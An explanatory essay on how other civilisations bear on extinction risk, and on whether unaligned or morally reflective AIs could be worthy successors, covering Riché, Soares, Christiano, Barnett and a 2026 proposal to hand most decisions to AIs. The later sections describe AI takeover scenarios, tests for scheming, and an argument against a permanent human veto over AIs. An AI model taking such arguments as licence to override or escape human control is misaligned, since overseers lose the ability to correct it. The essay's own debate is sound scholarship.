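Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect some life on Earth to survive most disasters that could drive humanity extinct. The exceptions they mention are some cosmic catastrophes, certain forms of nanotechnology and unaligned AI. Whatever survived would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve into a technological civilisation.

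Maxime Riché, who wrote a 2025 series of posts on what other civilisations would mean for efforts to improve the far future, expects Earth to stay habitable for another one to two billion years. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, he finds it plausible that life tends to become more intelligent and better at evolving. If so, human extinction might only delay the settlement of space. The loss from a 300-million-year delay would be 3 per cent of a ten-billion-year future, plus whatever resources decayed in the meantime.

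The evidence for such a tendency is thin. Earth has had animals for more than half a billion years, and only one species has built a radio, which makes technological species look rare. But anyone who wonders about this must live on a planet where one has already appeared, so we can't infer from a single success how often it would happen again.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first post in Riché's series, quotes at length a 2023 exchange in which William MacAskill discussed what might follow human extinction. He said a reasonable person could believe there was a 90 per cent chance that another technologically capable species would evolve, and a 90 per cent chance that aliens would settle the solar systems humans would have settled. He did not present these as his own estimates. If both figures were right and the two events were independent, the chance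 that neither would happen would be 1 per cent.

### Civilisations elsewhere

Nobody has found any sign of extraterrestrials, and from this Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, guesses that the nearest are more than 100 million light-years away. Two civilisations that far apart could still compete, because each would have billions of years to spread. Toby Ord, replying to MacAskill, thought humans were more likely to be alone in the part of the universe they can affect, though he found the alternative quite plausible.

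Riché's Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is the claim that civilisations will take most of the resources whether or not humanity spreads through space. He assesses it with two models of how often civilisations arise and how they expand. In Finnveden's cautious 2019 model, humanity gets about 5 per cent of the resources within its reach, and other civilisations would take 64 per cent of that share if humans never appeared. In Tristan Cook's 2022 model, which Riché prefers, they would take 84 per cent.

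These percentages are Riché's averages over many possible universes, some crowded and some nearly empty, not the chance that aliens exist. The weight he gives each universe depends on whether one accepts causal or evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect to be true if one takes it. The two give different results in a large enough universe, which might contain exact copies of Earth and everyone on it. Those copies would choose whatever we choose, so on the evidential theory we should count what they achieve along with what we achieve.

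Suppose, for example, that two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty kind, humans would get 100 units of resources that nobody else would use. In the crowded kind, they would get 50, and others would take 90 per cent of those if humans weren't there. On the causal theory, humans can expect 75 units, of which others would recover 22.5, or 30 per cent. If the crowded universe contains 100 times as many copies of us, it gets 100 times the weight on the evidential theory, and the share that others would recover rises to 88 per cent. This effect is limited because our copies see no aliens either, and few civilisations in a very crowded universe would be in that position.

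Riché concludes that the hypothesis is mostly false on the causal theory and largely true on the evidential one. He adds that someone unsure which theory is right may still follow the evidential one, because the number of copies would outweigh anything that matters on the causal theory. He admits that this argument isn't fully rigorous. It also resembles the reasoning by which a small credence in an enormous future outweighs everything else, so anyone who distrusts that reasoning has the same reason to distrust this argument.

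### What extinction would cost

Let *q* be the share of humanity's reachable resources that others would claim if humans died out. Let *k* be the value they would get from each unit, as a multiple of what humans and their successors would have got. Others would then produce *qk* of the value that humans would have produced, so extinction loses

1 − *qk*

of it. If others would claim half the resources and use each unit 80 per cent as well, they would produce 40 per cent of the value, and extinction would lose 60 per cent.

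| Share others would claim (*q*) | Value lost if *k* is 0.8 | *k* at which extinction loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 2 |
| 0.64 | 49% | 1.6 |
| 0.84 | 33% | 1.2 |

Someone who judges only by the total should prefer to leave the universe to others if *qk* is greater than 1. If others would claim half the resources, they would have to use each unit more than twice as well as we would. Believing that humans are somewhat worse than the average civilisation would justify this preference only if others would also claim nearly everything.

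How humanity ends matters too. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the resources for others, whereas an unaligned AI that spread through space would shut them out. If it filled the galaxies with something worthless, the value that aliens would have created would be lost as well as ours. With *q* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.8, an AI that takes everything is worse than extinction by pandemic if it yields less than 40 per cent of the value humans would have produced.

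Maxwell Tabarrok drew a further conclusion in 2022, in a passage that Riché's first post reprints. He argued that if intelligent life proves to be common, people who care about all of it should accept more risk. Suppose humans can choose a safe future worth 50 or gamble on one worth 100, and go extinct if they lose. If there is no other intelligent life, they need a better than even chance of winning. If other intelligent life would create a future worth 40 after humans died out, a chance just above one in six is enough. But the lower chance is enough only if a failed gamble leaves the resources for others to use, and a superintelligence might escape control and take everything.

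### Optimists and pessimists about humanity

The formula 1 − *qk* assumes that the human future would be good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a more general version that also works for people who expect humanity to do more harm than good in space.

Let V be the value and D the disvalue that human settlement would create, so that it is worth V − D overall. They expect another civilisation to have a worse ratio of value to disvalue by our standards, equal to *r* times ours, where *r* is between 0 and 1. They also expect it to create less of both, because it would spend more of its effort on things that are neutral to us, so they multiply the combined amount V + D by a number *a*, also between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that such a civilisation settles space after humans die out, then human extinction is worth

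*p* × *a*(V + D) × (*r*V/D − 1)/(*r*V/D + 1)

If *a* is 1 and *r* and *p* are both 0.5, an optimist who expects 80 units of value and 20 of disvalue from humans rates human settlement at 60 and extinction at about 17. Survival is therefore worth 43 to the optimist, compared with 60 in an empty universe. A pessimist who expects 20 units of value and 80 of disvalue rates human settlement at −60, but rates extinction at about −39 because something worse may follow. For the pessimist, survival is therefore worse than extinction by only 21. If the probability that others would settle space were above 77 per cent, the pessimist should want humans to survive so as to keep the others out.

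The pessimist's estimate changes by 39 and the optimist's by only 17. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that people evenly divided between the two outlooks should value human survival more highly once they consider other civilisations.

This asymmetry depends on *r* being less than 1. They think it is because what we would want after ideal reflection probably depends partly on human culture or on how human brains work, and a civilisation that came from us is more likely to share those wants. Several readers of a draft disagreed, saying they imagined that their reflected preferences would have nothing specifically human about them. If these readers are right, *r* may well be 1. The optimist and the pessimist in the example would then each move by 30, and other civilisations would give someone evenly divided no reason to value human survival more.

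Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider why humans might be worse than their replacements. Intelligent ants, for example, might coordinate better than we do, and so be less likely to build an AI they couldn't control. Such an AI might be worse than an ant civilisation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give arguments like this little weight because they rely on very specific guesses.

### Do civilisations that reach space resemble each other?

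Riché's second hypothesis, the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, is that humanity's space-faring civilisation would produce about as much value per unit of resources as others would. If so, *k* is close to 1.

His main argument is that we know very little. We can't predict what our own descendants will do in a billion years, let alone how that depends on their having had human ancestors. He therefore thinks we should assume that humanity is typical, and not expect much more or less from it than from anyone else unless we see that it is strongly abnormal.

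He also argues that reaching space involves a series of contests, some close to winner-takes-all, which narrow down who gets there. Life made of carbon and water probably wins the first, since its ingredients are common and its chemistry is versatile. Planets have to be large enough to hold an atmosphere and keep their tectonic plates moving, but not so large that their gravity prevents big animals from evolving. The species that gets ahead on each planet is likely to be a social, large-brained land animal that can grip things. Within that species, the regions with the best farmland, energy supplies and trade routes have an advantage, then the countries with the most economic freedom, then the companies that can grow fastest.

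The last contest is over who influences the first superintelligences. Riché thinks the winners on Earth might number from ten to ten thousand people. He expects them to be intelligent, rich, scientifically minded and good at working in teams, and thinks their counterparts elsewhere might be much the same. They may also share some moral habits, because helping relatives, returning favours and protecting one's reputation are useful to social creatures in many environments.

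These contests mostly select for ability, and people with very different aims can be equally able. An ambitious company director and an ambitious general might both qualify, and then fill the galaxy with different things. Even closely related species can differ a good deal in temperament. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, thinks a civilisation of bonobos might be more compassionate than ours, and one of chimpanzees much less compassionate. Riché says that his account of the contests leaves out the arguments against it.

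### Riché's conclusion about extinction

Riché guesses that other civilisations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as ours. His calculations use a slightly more cautious 90 per cent. He multiplies this by the 84 per cent of resources that others would recover and rounds the result to 75 per cent. Preventing extinction would then be worth a quarter of what it would be worth if space would otherwise stay empty.

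He builds this into a small model. Let *s* be the probability that humanity creates a space-faring civilisation, and *a* the probability that this civilisation is aligned with good values, given that it exists. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and an unaligned one nothing. If humanity creates neither, others produce *c*. The expected value of the future is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*c*

Raising *s* a little, with *a* unchanged, adds value in proportion to *a* − *c*. This difference equals *a* in an empty universe, where *c* is zero, but only a quarter of *a* when *c* is three-quarters of *a*. The value of raising *a* is the same in both cases. In Riché's more optimistic scenario, where humanity has an even chance of ending up with an aligned civilisation, reducing the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics is 56 per cent as valuable as the same effort on alignment if nobody else would settle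 space, and 14 per cent as valuable if others would.

He therefore recommends that people concerned mainly with the far future give nuclear and biological risks a much lower priority and work instead on making sure that any civilisation that spreads from Earth is a good one. He notes that nuclear and biological risks would still matter for the sake of people alive now.

One of his proposals, which he calls "Plan B", makes sense only if there are others to leave the resources to. Developers would train early AI systems to prefer not to colonise space. If they later found that they could reliably correct a system, they could remove this preference. If they lost control of the system first, it would at least not spread into space. In an empty universe, Plan B achieves nothing in Riché's model, because an unaligned AI is worth zero whether or not it spreads. If others would use the resources,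 Plan B is 56 per cent as valuable as work on alignment in the same optimistic scenario. He doesn't claim that this training would be easy, and an uncontrolled AI might well discard the preference along with everything else its developers had tried to teach it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the idea that civilisations have similar value, arguing that people can steer the human future towards whatever they judge best but have no influence over what aliens do. Riché answered that his hypothesis is about expected value, whereas how much difference we can make is a matter of marginal value. The commenter denied confusing the two, and argued that the future could go in many directions, some far better than others, and that we can affect which of them humanity takes.

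Steering can lower *k*. Suppose any civilisation's future has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, so its expected value is 10.9. If people's efforts will raise humanity's chance to 20 per cent, the human future is worth 20.8, and the aliens' is about half as good. But the aliens presumably have reformers too, so the difference lasts only if ours are unusually successful or theirs steer towards things we wouldn't value. The commenter's point is stronger as advice about where to put one's effort, and Riché agrees that people should concentrate on improving the human future.

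### Is humanity better or worse than average?

The reply about steering works only if human values are unusual, or at least if we prefer them. Finnveden points out that if there are no objective moral facts, humans are more likely than aliens to share your values because you are human. He adds that goals may converge to some extent, so it isn't clear how large this effect is.

Humans may also be unusually compassionate. Riché quotes Tomasik's suggestion that we are, and that this is why anyone raises the question. A random species would probably value something else more. In 2021, Anthony DiGiovanni mentioned that people have extended moral concern from their own tribe to other humans and, to some extent, to animals.

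DiGiovanni sets this against the growth of factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries, and the finding that humans are uniquely prone among primates to planned aggression. These facts show that humans can be terrible, but not that we are worse than other civilisations, since we have never seen one. We are also likely to be biased in our own favour in the comparison.

Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species would have to stop fighting itself before it could settle space, so whoever replaced us might be more peaceful than us. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule, or strong loyalty to one's own group, might also keep the peace, without any concern for outsiders. The same applies to humans, who might also settle space under a dictatorship.

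Our resemblance to our successors could also make things worse. Tomasik observes that minds inspired by ours might experience more of what we would recognise as suffering, because they would be built more like us. Aliens who cared about something we find meaningless would create less value by our standards, but also less disvalue. This is a problem for anyone who argues that *k* is low because alien values are strange, since strange values would bring the total closer to zero, which is an improvement if one expects the human future to be bad.

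DiGiovanni concludes that no argument on this question is likely to be robust, because we have a sample of one. Like Riché, he takes this as a reason to work on the quality of future lives instead of on whether humanity survives.

### Soares's ranking

In 2022 Soares ranked four scenarios from best to worst: humans with a superintelligence that does what they ideally want, humans who never build one, aliens with a superintelligence that does what the aliens ideally want, and unaligned AI. He guessed that each is much worse than the one before, but stressed that his numbers were rough and that he might revise them after a few more minutes' thought.

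The first scenario ranks highest partly by definition, since it assumes that humans have solved alignment. But Soares also thinks intelligence matters enormously in working out what a good future would be. He expects that humans who gave up superintelligence permanently would end up with a future orders of magnitude worse.

He also gives them a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of their part of the universe, a 50 per cent chance of losing it to evolved aliens, and a 30 per cent chance of losing it to unaligned AI built by aliens. Combining his expectations for each case, he gives about 39 per cent to outcomes that are at least "pretty good", 3 per cent to a mild dystopia, and 42 per cent to a mediocre future with nobody conscious in it.

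The third scenario interests him most. He thinks a random alien civilisation would probably be much better than an empty universe, and that sadistic aliens are rare. Evolution would have shaped them much as it shaped us, so they may care about some things we recognise. Still, he suspects that a universe run by aliens would be orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans of ordinary intelligence, provided nobody conquered the humans.

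One reason is that Soares doesn't expect many aliens to be conscious. He thinks human consciousness is something of an accident of evolution, and that a species could master science and technology without it. If his picture of the mind isn't badly mistaken, he puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious, rather than few, at between one to two and one to three. Someone who counts only welfare would lower *k* a good deal for this reason, though that wouldn't settle its value, since aliens and the machines they build might differ in whether they are conscious. Soares doubts that consciousness is all that counts. He finds it plausible that humans would be glad to share the universe with a civilisation of unfeeling crystals, if the crystals had an interesting history and were good company.

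Soares's other reason is that he thinks our values are complicated, and other species are unlikely to have arrived at exactly the same ones. He anticipates the complaint that this is prejudice in favour of humans. He wants a future full of strange and varied minds, and would rather humans met aliens than had the universe to themselves. But concern for all kinds of minds is, as far as we know, a human value. Soares imagines ant-people who would kill us and lay eggs in our corpses if they could, and who are about to wipe out a weaker species. Caring about everyone doesn't require us to be indifferent between what the ant-people want and what we want.

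Soares and Riché disagree mainly about *k*, and neither's figure comes from measurement. Suppose others would claim 84 per cent of the resources. Riché guesses that they would create 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit as we would, in which case extinction would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Soares's "orders of magnitude" would allow aliens to create only a hundredth as much value per unit, in which case extinction would lose more than 99 per cent.

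The disagreement matters most to people who are pessimistic about AI. Soares thinks humanity's chances of solving alignment are poor, but his wild guess is that only a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves by failing at it. Suppose humans have a 10 per cent chance of success, aliens would claim 84 per cent of the resources, and two-thirds of them succeed. If aliens who succeed do 80 per cent as well as humans who succeed, the universe without us is worth 45 per cent of the best human future, while our survival is worth 10 per cent. If they do only 1 per cent as well, the universe without us is worth about half of 1 per cent, and our survival is far better. The calculation covers only distant space, so it excludes the deaths of everyone alive. It also assumes a fixed 10 per cent chance of success, which people could try to raise. Soares rejects the idea that humanity should destroy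 itself and hope aliens fill the gap.

He expects unaligned AI to do worst. Developers train AI systems to do well at tasks that need intelligence, whereas evolution favours whatever survives and multiplies. He thinks evolution is much more likely to produce kind or conscious creatures. He is 90 per cent confident that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

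If he is right about the order, an unaligned AI that spreads through space could easily be worse than extinction. Suppose it produces a tenth as much value from each unit of resources as aliens would. If aliens would otherwise have claimed more than a tenth of the resources it takes, it does more harm than a disaster that only kills everyone.

Soares doubts that making AI training more like evolution would work. He thinks an AI raised among competing AIs and rewarded for multiplying would still kill us, because its architecture and surroundings would differ too much from those of living things. His doubt also applies to Paul Christiano's idea of taking a successor from a simulated civilisation, unless the simulation reproduced whatever made some evolved creatures kind.

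## When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Calling an AI unaligned doesn't specify what it wants, and Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that far too few people had thought about this. He saw two ways the result could be good if AI systems spread through the universe and achieved their goals. The AIs might be doing what humans want, or humans might have reason to be glad that the AIs are flourishing on their own terms. He spent most of his time on the first possibility and regarded the second as a plausible Plan B.

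He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than gamble on a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. He guessed that building a good successor could recover a quarter of the expected value that humanity would lose by building unaligned AI, though he said more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that if alignment failed as badly as possible, the loss would be close to 100 per cent, though probably not as bad as a barren Earth.

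### What an AI wants and what it feels

Christiano distinguishes between whether an AI has preferences that it would be good to satisfy and whether it can suffer and benefit, two properties that people easily confuse. He thinks the preferences matter far more in the long run, because a powerful AI will use its resources to get what it wants. For example, an AI that feels nothing but wants galaxies full of happy creatures would add trillions of happy minds to the universe, while a blissfully happy AI that wants galaxies full of paperclips would add only its own.

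He also doubts that good experiences would arise by chance. If an AI wants a certain kind of object, and those objects happen to be conscious, he still expects little value from them because nobody is trying to give them good lives. A commenter replied that this assumes an agent with clear preferences will be in charge. Evolution and competition might instead produce artificial creatures with muddled preferences and excellent lives, and then their experiences would matter a great deal.

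Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, much as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks a company is an equally realistic comparison, though he considers both analogies crude. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit, which might be morally valuable but isn't obviously so.

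He worries that this kind of sympathy will be easy to exploit. Developers will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, so a PepsiCo-like system might become better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. He acknowledges the opposite danger, that people will be cruel to machines that deserve better, but people can treat a conscious AI well without giving it control of the universe.

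### Handing over to a simulated civilisation

Christiano also disagrees with people who think that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to harm the people of Alpha Centauri for many of the reasons that he would hesitate to harm the people of another country. If humans can't reliably align AI, then insisting on an aligned one means running a serious risk of extinction, and a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over to something alien. He would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity did, so he imagines a way to make one that nearly does:

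1. Simulate an Earth-like planet, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces intelligent life and a civilisation.
2. Before the simulated civilisation becomes as mature as ours, check whether it would hand control to a civilisation like itself if it were in our position.
3. If it would, show it the real world and hand over.

The simulated people would have some advantages over us. They might run a thousand times faster, no ecological disaster could kill them, and they wouldn't think much more slowly than any AI they built. If every civilisation followed the plan, each would give up its planet and get a new one inside another civilisation's simulation. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

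The check matters because some civilisations would refuse to hand over. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, of which half are nice (willing to hand over their planets) and half are mean (unwilling). Any civilisation that keeps its planet has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, while successors face no such risk. If nobody hands over, each group ends up with about 45 planets. If the nice ones hand over to civilisations picked at random, about 25 of their 50 planets go to mean successors, leaving the mean with 70 planets and the nice with 25. With a reliable check, the nice have 50 and the mean have 45.

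If only one civilisation in ten passes, the simulators have to try about ten times. Christiano suggests saving effort by simulating individuals and small groups as they make the relevant decisions. To predict what the modern world would do, he thinks one might never need to run more than 100,000 people at once. The simulated people would have to believe they had evolved naturally, so they would need a plausible fossil record and sky.

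Christiano thinks the plan makes sense on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which position it was in. Even someone who considers only what their own choice will cause has a reason to cooperate. They might be in a simulation where someone is checking whether they are nice, and if so, they get out by agreeing to hand over. This depends on the simulators being able to tell real niceness from an act. Christiano calls the scheme "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical as a way to build AI, but he uses it to show that good unaligned successors are possible.

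Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, responded by dividing good successors into two groups. A directly good successor does things in our part of the universe that are good by our values. An indirectly good successor might fill our galaxies with something we don't care about. But our policy of handing over control is linked to the policies of others like us, so an AI that shares our values gets control somewhere else. Someone who cares only about human values could therefore have a reason to hand over control to aliens.

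Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he thought the line between the two was blurred. Wei Dai also warned that someone who values the welfare of aliens for its own sake, and then adopts a decision theory that recommends being nice to them, may count the same intuition twice and become too generous. Christiano partly agreed, saying that if decision theory explains the appeal of the golden rule, that appeal is weaker evidence about what he values.

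### Circles and chains

The check is hard to carry out because a simulated civilisation should pass only if it would apply the same check before handing over control itself. If it would hand over to anybody, giving it control is equivalent to giving control to a random civilisation. The simulators therefore have to predict how the simulated people would predict the behaviour of others, who would be making similar predictions in turn.

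Christiano thought one could mostly watch the aliens and see whether they tried to run the scheme. A critic pointed out that a perfectly simulated civilisation uses less computing power than its simulators have, and any civilisation it simulates uses less again. Simulators who relied on perfect simulation could therefore only pass control to smaller and smaller civilisations. Without it, they would have to guess about alien societies, which the critic thought might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that anyone who could rerun evolution could run a great many experiments on the aliens, and could also ask them for help. It should also take much less computing power to simulate someone who *thinks* they have seen the result of a huge computation than to run the computation.

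The critic also compared the possible handovers to a network, in which each civilisation either passes control to another or reaches an end, such as building an aligned AI or going extinct. Suppose that each civilisation has a 30 per cent chance of a good end, a 10 per cent chance of a bad one and a 60 per cent chance of handing over. The total chance of a good end is

0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6² × 0.3 + … = 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 75%

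The odds are three to one in favour of a good end, the same as for each civilisation that doesn't hand over. A chain of handovers therefore helps only if later civilisations have better odds than earlier ones. If every civilisation hands over, the chain never ends. Christiano can say that the odds improve because simulated people face an easier alignment problem. Another commenter worried that the simulated civilisation might build its own AI, aligned or not, before the simulators had learned enough about it.

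### Aligned by accident?

One reader thought the example defeated its purpose. The reader argued that if we would hand the universe to a simulated civilisation, it must be because we expect its values to be roughly like ours, so the answer to Christiano's question would be that an unaligned AI is valuable when it is actually aligned.

This is partly a dispute about words. In Christiano's sense, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its owner wants, even if it buys the owner apples because it wrongly believes the owner likes them. An AI that happens to love everything its makers love, but pays no attention to what they want, is unaligned. The reader would call the first AI unaligned and the second aligned.

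The objection doesn't cover Wei Dai's indirectly good successors, whose values could be quite unlike ours. It also doesn't rule out that people who can't make an AI follow their wishes might still be able to choose what sort of process produces it. Another commenter expected a randomly generated AI to be a bad successor, because most human values make sense only for minds similar to ours, but thought that rerunning evolution might produce something close enough.

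Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned successor that was probably good. With an aligned AI, humanity could think for longer and hand over later, while a handover to an unaligned AI would be final.

### Would aligned AIs do any better?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that, on the total view, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and may be close to zero, because AIs will satisfy their preferences whether or not humans share them. Alignment would matter on this view if aligned AIs were more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to fill the universe with conscious beings, but Barnett finds only weak reasons to expect either.

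Barnett expects most sophisticated minds to be conscious. He also says that aligned and unaligned AIs will probably learn from the same human writing, so both should pick up human ideas about what is valuable, and an obsession with paperclips is unlikely. Even a paperclip maximiser might enjoy its work. He doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and satisfying either could make somebody happy.

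Few humans want to fill the universe with conscious beings. Birth rates are falling, and people create conscious creatures mostly to use them, as with animals raised for meat. Most people also want to preserve wild places, and an AI that respected this wish would leave land empty that could have held data centres full of happy minds. Alignment might also make a small number of humans extremely rich, using resources that could have supported a far larger population of AIs. Barnett does think alignment is clearly worthwhile for the sake of people now alive, for whom extinction would be terrible.

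A critic who works on AI safety replied that he was looking for value in the wrong place. The critic expects nearly all of it to come from resources that somebody deliberately uses to create good lives, with very little arising as a side effect of other activity. Say that a unit of resources produces 1 unit of welfare if its owner spends it on ordinary consumption, and *d* units if its owner tries to create the best lives possible. If humans spend a tenth of their resources in this second way, the total per unit is

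0.9 + 0.1*d*

If unaligned AIs spend everything on ordinary consumption, their total is 1. Humans do about 11 times as well when *d* is 100, and equally well when *d* is 1.

Barnett in effect argues for a low *d*, saying that when an AI makes itself intensely happy for selfish reasons, that should count for as much as making somebody else equally happy. The critic answered that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so most of the computing power they own would produce very little welfare. AIs trained by current methods will probably want certain outcomes rather than certain experiences. Altruists might also end up with more than their original share of computing power, because people who mainly want status would sell theirs cheaply and compete for land on Earth or the prettiest stars.

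Barnett then asked why humans would be more altruistic than AIs. The critic expected thoughtful humans to converge on views like the critic's own after long reflection, and expected training to give AIs messier and more peculiar values. The critic declined to set out the full argument, and their disagreement remained largely about these forecasts.

Another commenter, Rohin, imagined a million sets of values that fit humanity's moral concepts. Humans and AIs each hold a random sample of a thousand, except that Rohin knows the human sample includes his own values. The chance that the AIs' sample also includes them is only one in a thousand. This is a good reason for someone with unusual values to favour humans over AIs. It is weaker if AIs learn their values from people, because their sample would then overlap with the human one.

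Barnett's critic pointed out an odd consequence of his position. If both humans and unaligned AIs would leave most possible value unrealised, Barnett should be very excited about persuading humanity to give most of its resources to a carefully designed AI whose moral views people could agree were reasonable.

### How narrow is the target?

Whether an unaligned AI would be a good successor depends a great deal on how hard it is to reach a very good future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares the problem to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew may arrive because the island is large and near, because they navigate well, or because they can send out smaller boats and only some of these need to get there. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reject the view that the island is large, which they call "easy eutopia". A eutopia is a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best one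 humanity could feasibly reach.

The range of very good futures could be narrow if a future's value is the product of several factors, because doing badly on any one of them would then greatly reduce the total. A civilisation that scored 60 per cent on each of five factors would achieve only about 8 per cent of the possible value.

MacAskill divides the problem into surviving, which means avoiding extinction or permanent loss of control, and flourishing, which is how good the future will be if we do survive. Let S be the chance of survival and F the expected value of a surviving future, as a fraction of the best feasible one. His illustrative figures are 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F. Certain survival would add

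(1 − S) × F = 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

S × (1 − F) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing the whole risk to survival. If S is 99 per cent and F is 1 per cent, the ratio rises to 9,801. MacAskill doesn't conclude that flourishing should have priority, because he thinks it may be much harder to do anything about it.

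His calculation assumes that futures run by misaligned AI are worth roughly zero, which Christiano and Barnett question. Suppose the whole 20 per cent risk comes from an AI takeover, and the AI's future is worth a fraction *u* of the best feasible one. Preventing the takeover then adds 0.2 × (0.1 − *u*). This covers only the value of the long-run future and leaves out the harm to anyone the AI would kill.

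| Value of the AI's future (*u*) | Value added by preventing takeover |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | −8% |

A low F therefore makes it easier for an AI to match us. If an aligned AI would achieve only a tenth of what is possible, a successor would need to achieve 9 per cent to meet Christiano's standard. But if F is low because the target is narrow, an AI with arbitrary goals is very unlikely to hit it either. Barnett's position is strongest if eutopia is easy to reach, since AIs could then reach it without sharing human aims. If it is hard, the agents in charge will probably have to be trying to reach it. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that these agents could be AI systems that worked out the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

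### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

In June 2026, Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's series, published a proposal to create successors of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, then a visiting scholar there. The AIs he has in mind would be aligned in the sense of having no hidden schemes against us, but they could revise their values after moral argument and act on conclusions that most humans rejected. He lists six things to look for first:

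- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, such as good behaviour when they could get away with bad.
- Philosophical aptitude: the AIs want to find moral truths, and sometimes hold views that humans don't.
- No lock-in: the AIs remain willing to change their values.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are far more capable than humans before they take over most decisions.
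- Testing: they have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company.

His case depends on the target being narrow. One plausible rival to the total view counts a new life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. Its supporters might regard a universe of barely happy minds as bad, while their ideal world might contain only about 1 per cent of the possible welfare. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that voters would follow the answer if they heard it.

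He guesses that a world without a handoff would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed a compromise between reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed the correct theory. Human control would then achieve less than 1 per cent of the possible value. On those figures, a handoff with a one in fifty chance of the best outcome would be worth taking even if every other outcome were worthless, which fits awkwardly with six demanding conditions. He does say that humans shouldn't hand over before solving alignment "unless the alternative is worse". Bostrom's point about delay is the better reason for caution, because time spent improving the odds takes up very little of a long future.

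Humans could still keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, while the AIs decided what to do with the rest. Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that this disenfranchises people by arguing that digital minds will probably vastly outnumber humans, so denying them power would disenfranchise far more beings. Giving digital minds political rights could therefore be enough to produce a handoff. He opposes a permanent human veto because he thinks it would help no more than letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would improve Carlsen's play.

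In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust once the AIs could betray them if they chose. They have handed over decisions once the AIs act on their own, even if a human still signs off on whatever they recommend. Either can happen without the other. Bentham's Bulldog's proposal involves both, and his critics object to both.

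One reader of the proposal worried mainly about trust, because companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind as nobody can rewrite a person's. They could build virtuous AIs, wait for the public to hand them power, and then change the AIs, capturing every institution at once. Giving AIs the vote would make this easier, since their owners could produce as many voters as they liked. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require rival companies' models to agree before anything important happened, with outside investigators checking for collusion. The reader thought a conspiracy could manipulate all the models, since only a few actors would need to take part.

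The quality of the decisions is also in doubt. On a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was better than humans at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work beyond one's own level. One idea is to let AIs design the tests for later AIs, but Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough. Clever AIs may not converge on good values, and if people reject moral conclusions during training because they look weird, they could lock in mediocre values. *Can AI do philosophy?*, Forethought's sequel to the proposal, gives odds of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AIs able to find the right answers to important moral questions.

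Reflection could also succeed and still turn out badly for humans. AIs might conclude that they should care only about themselves but cooperate with other powerful agents. They would then get on well with one another and have no reason to include us.

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. Some critics doubt that any law could force vastly superior AIs to give up power. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that the AIs might return it voluntarily, either because they discover that they can't make themselves trustworthy at higher levels of capability, or because they notice misaligned values spreading among them and want to hand back control before adopting those values themselves. The essay considers this likely enough that humans shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions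 in the meantime.

### Suffering as a by-product

An AI with no interest in welfare could still create minds that suffer. One commenter on Christiano's essay, who gives special weight to suffering, said they would be happy with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create lots more suffering. They then quoted a paper they had co-written on why an unaligned AI might do so.

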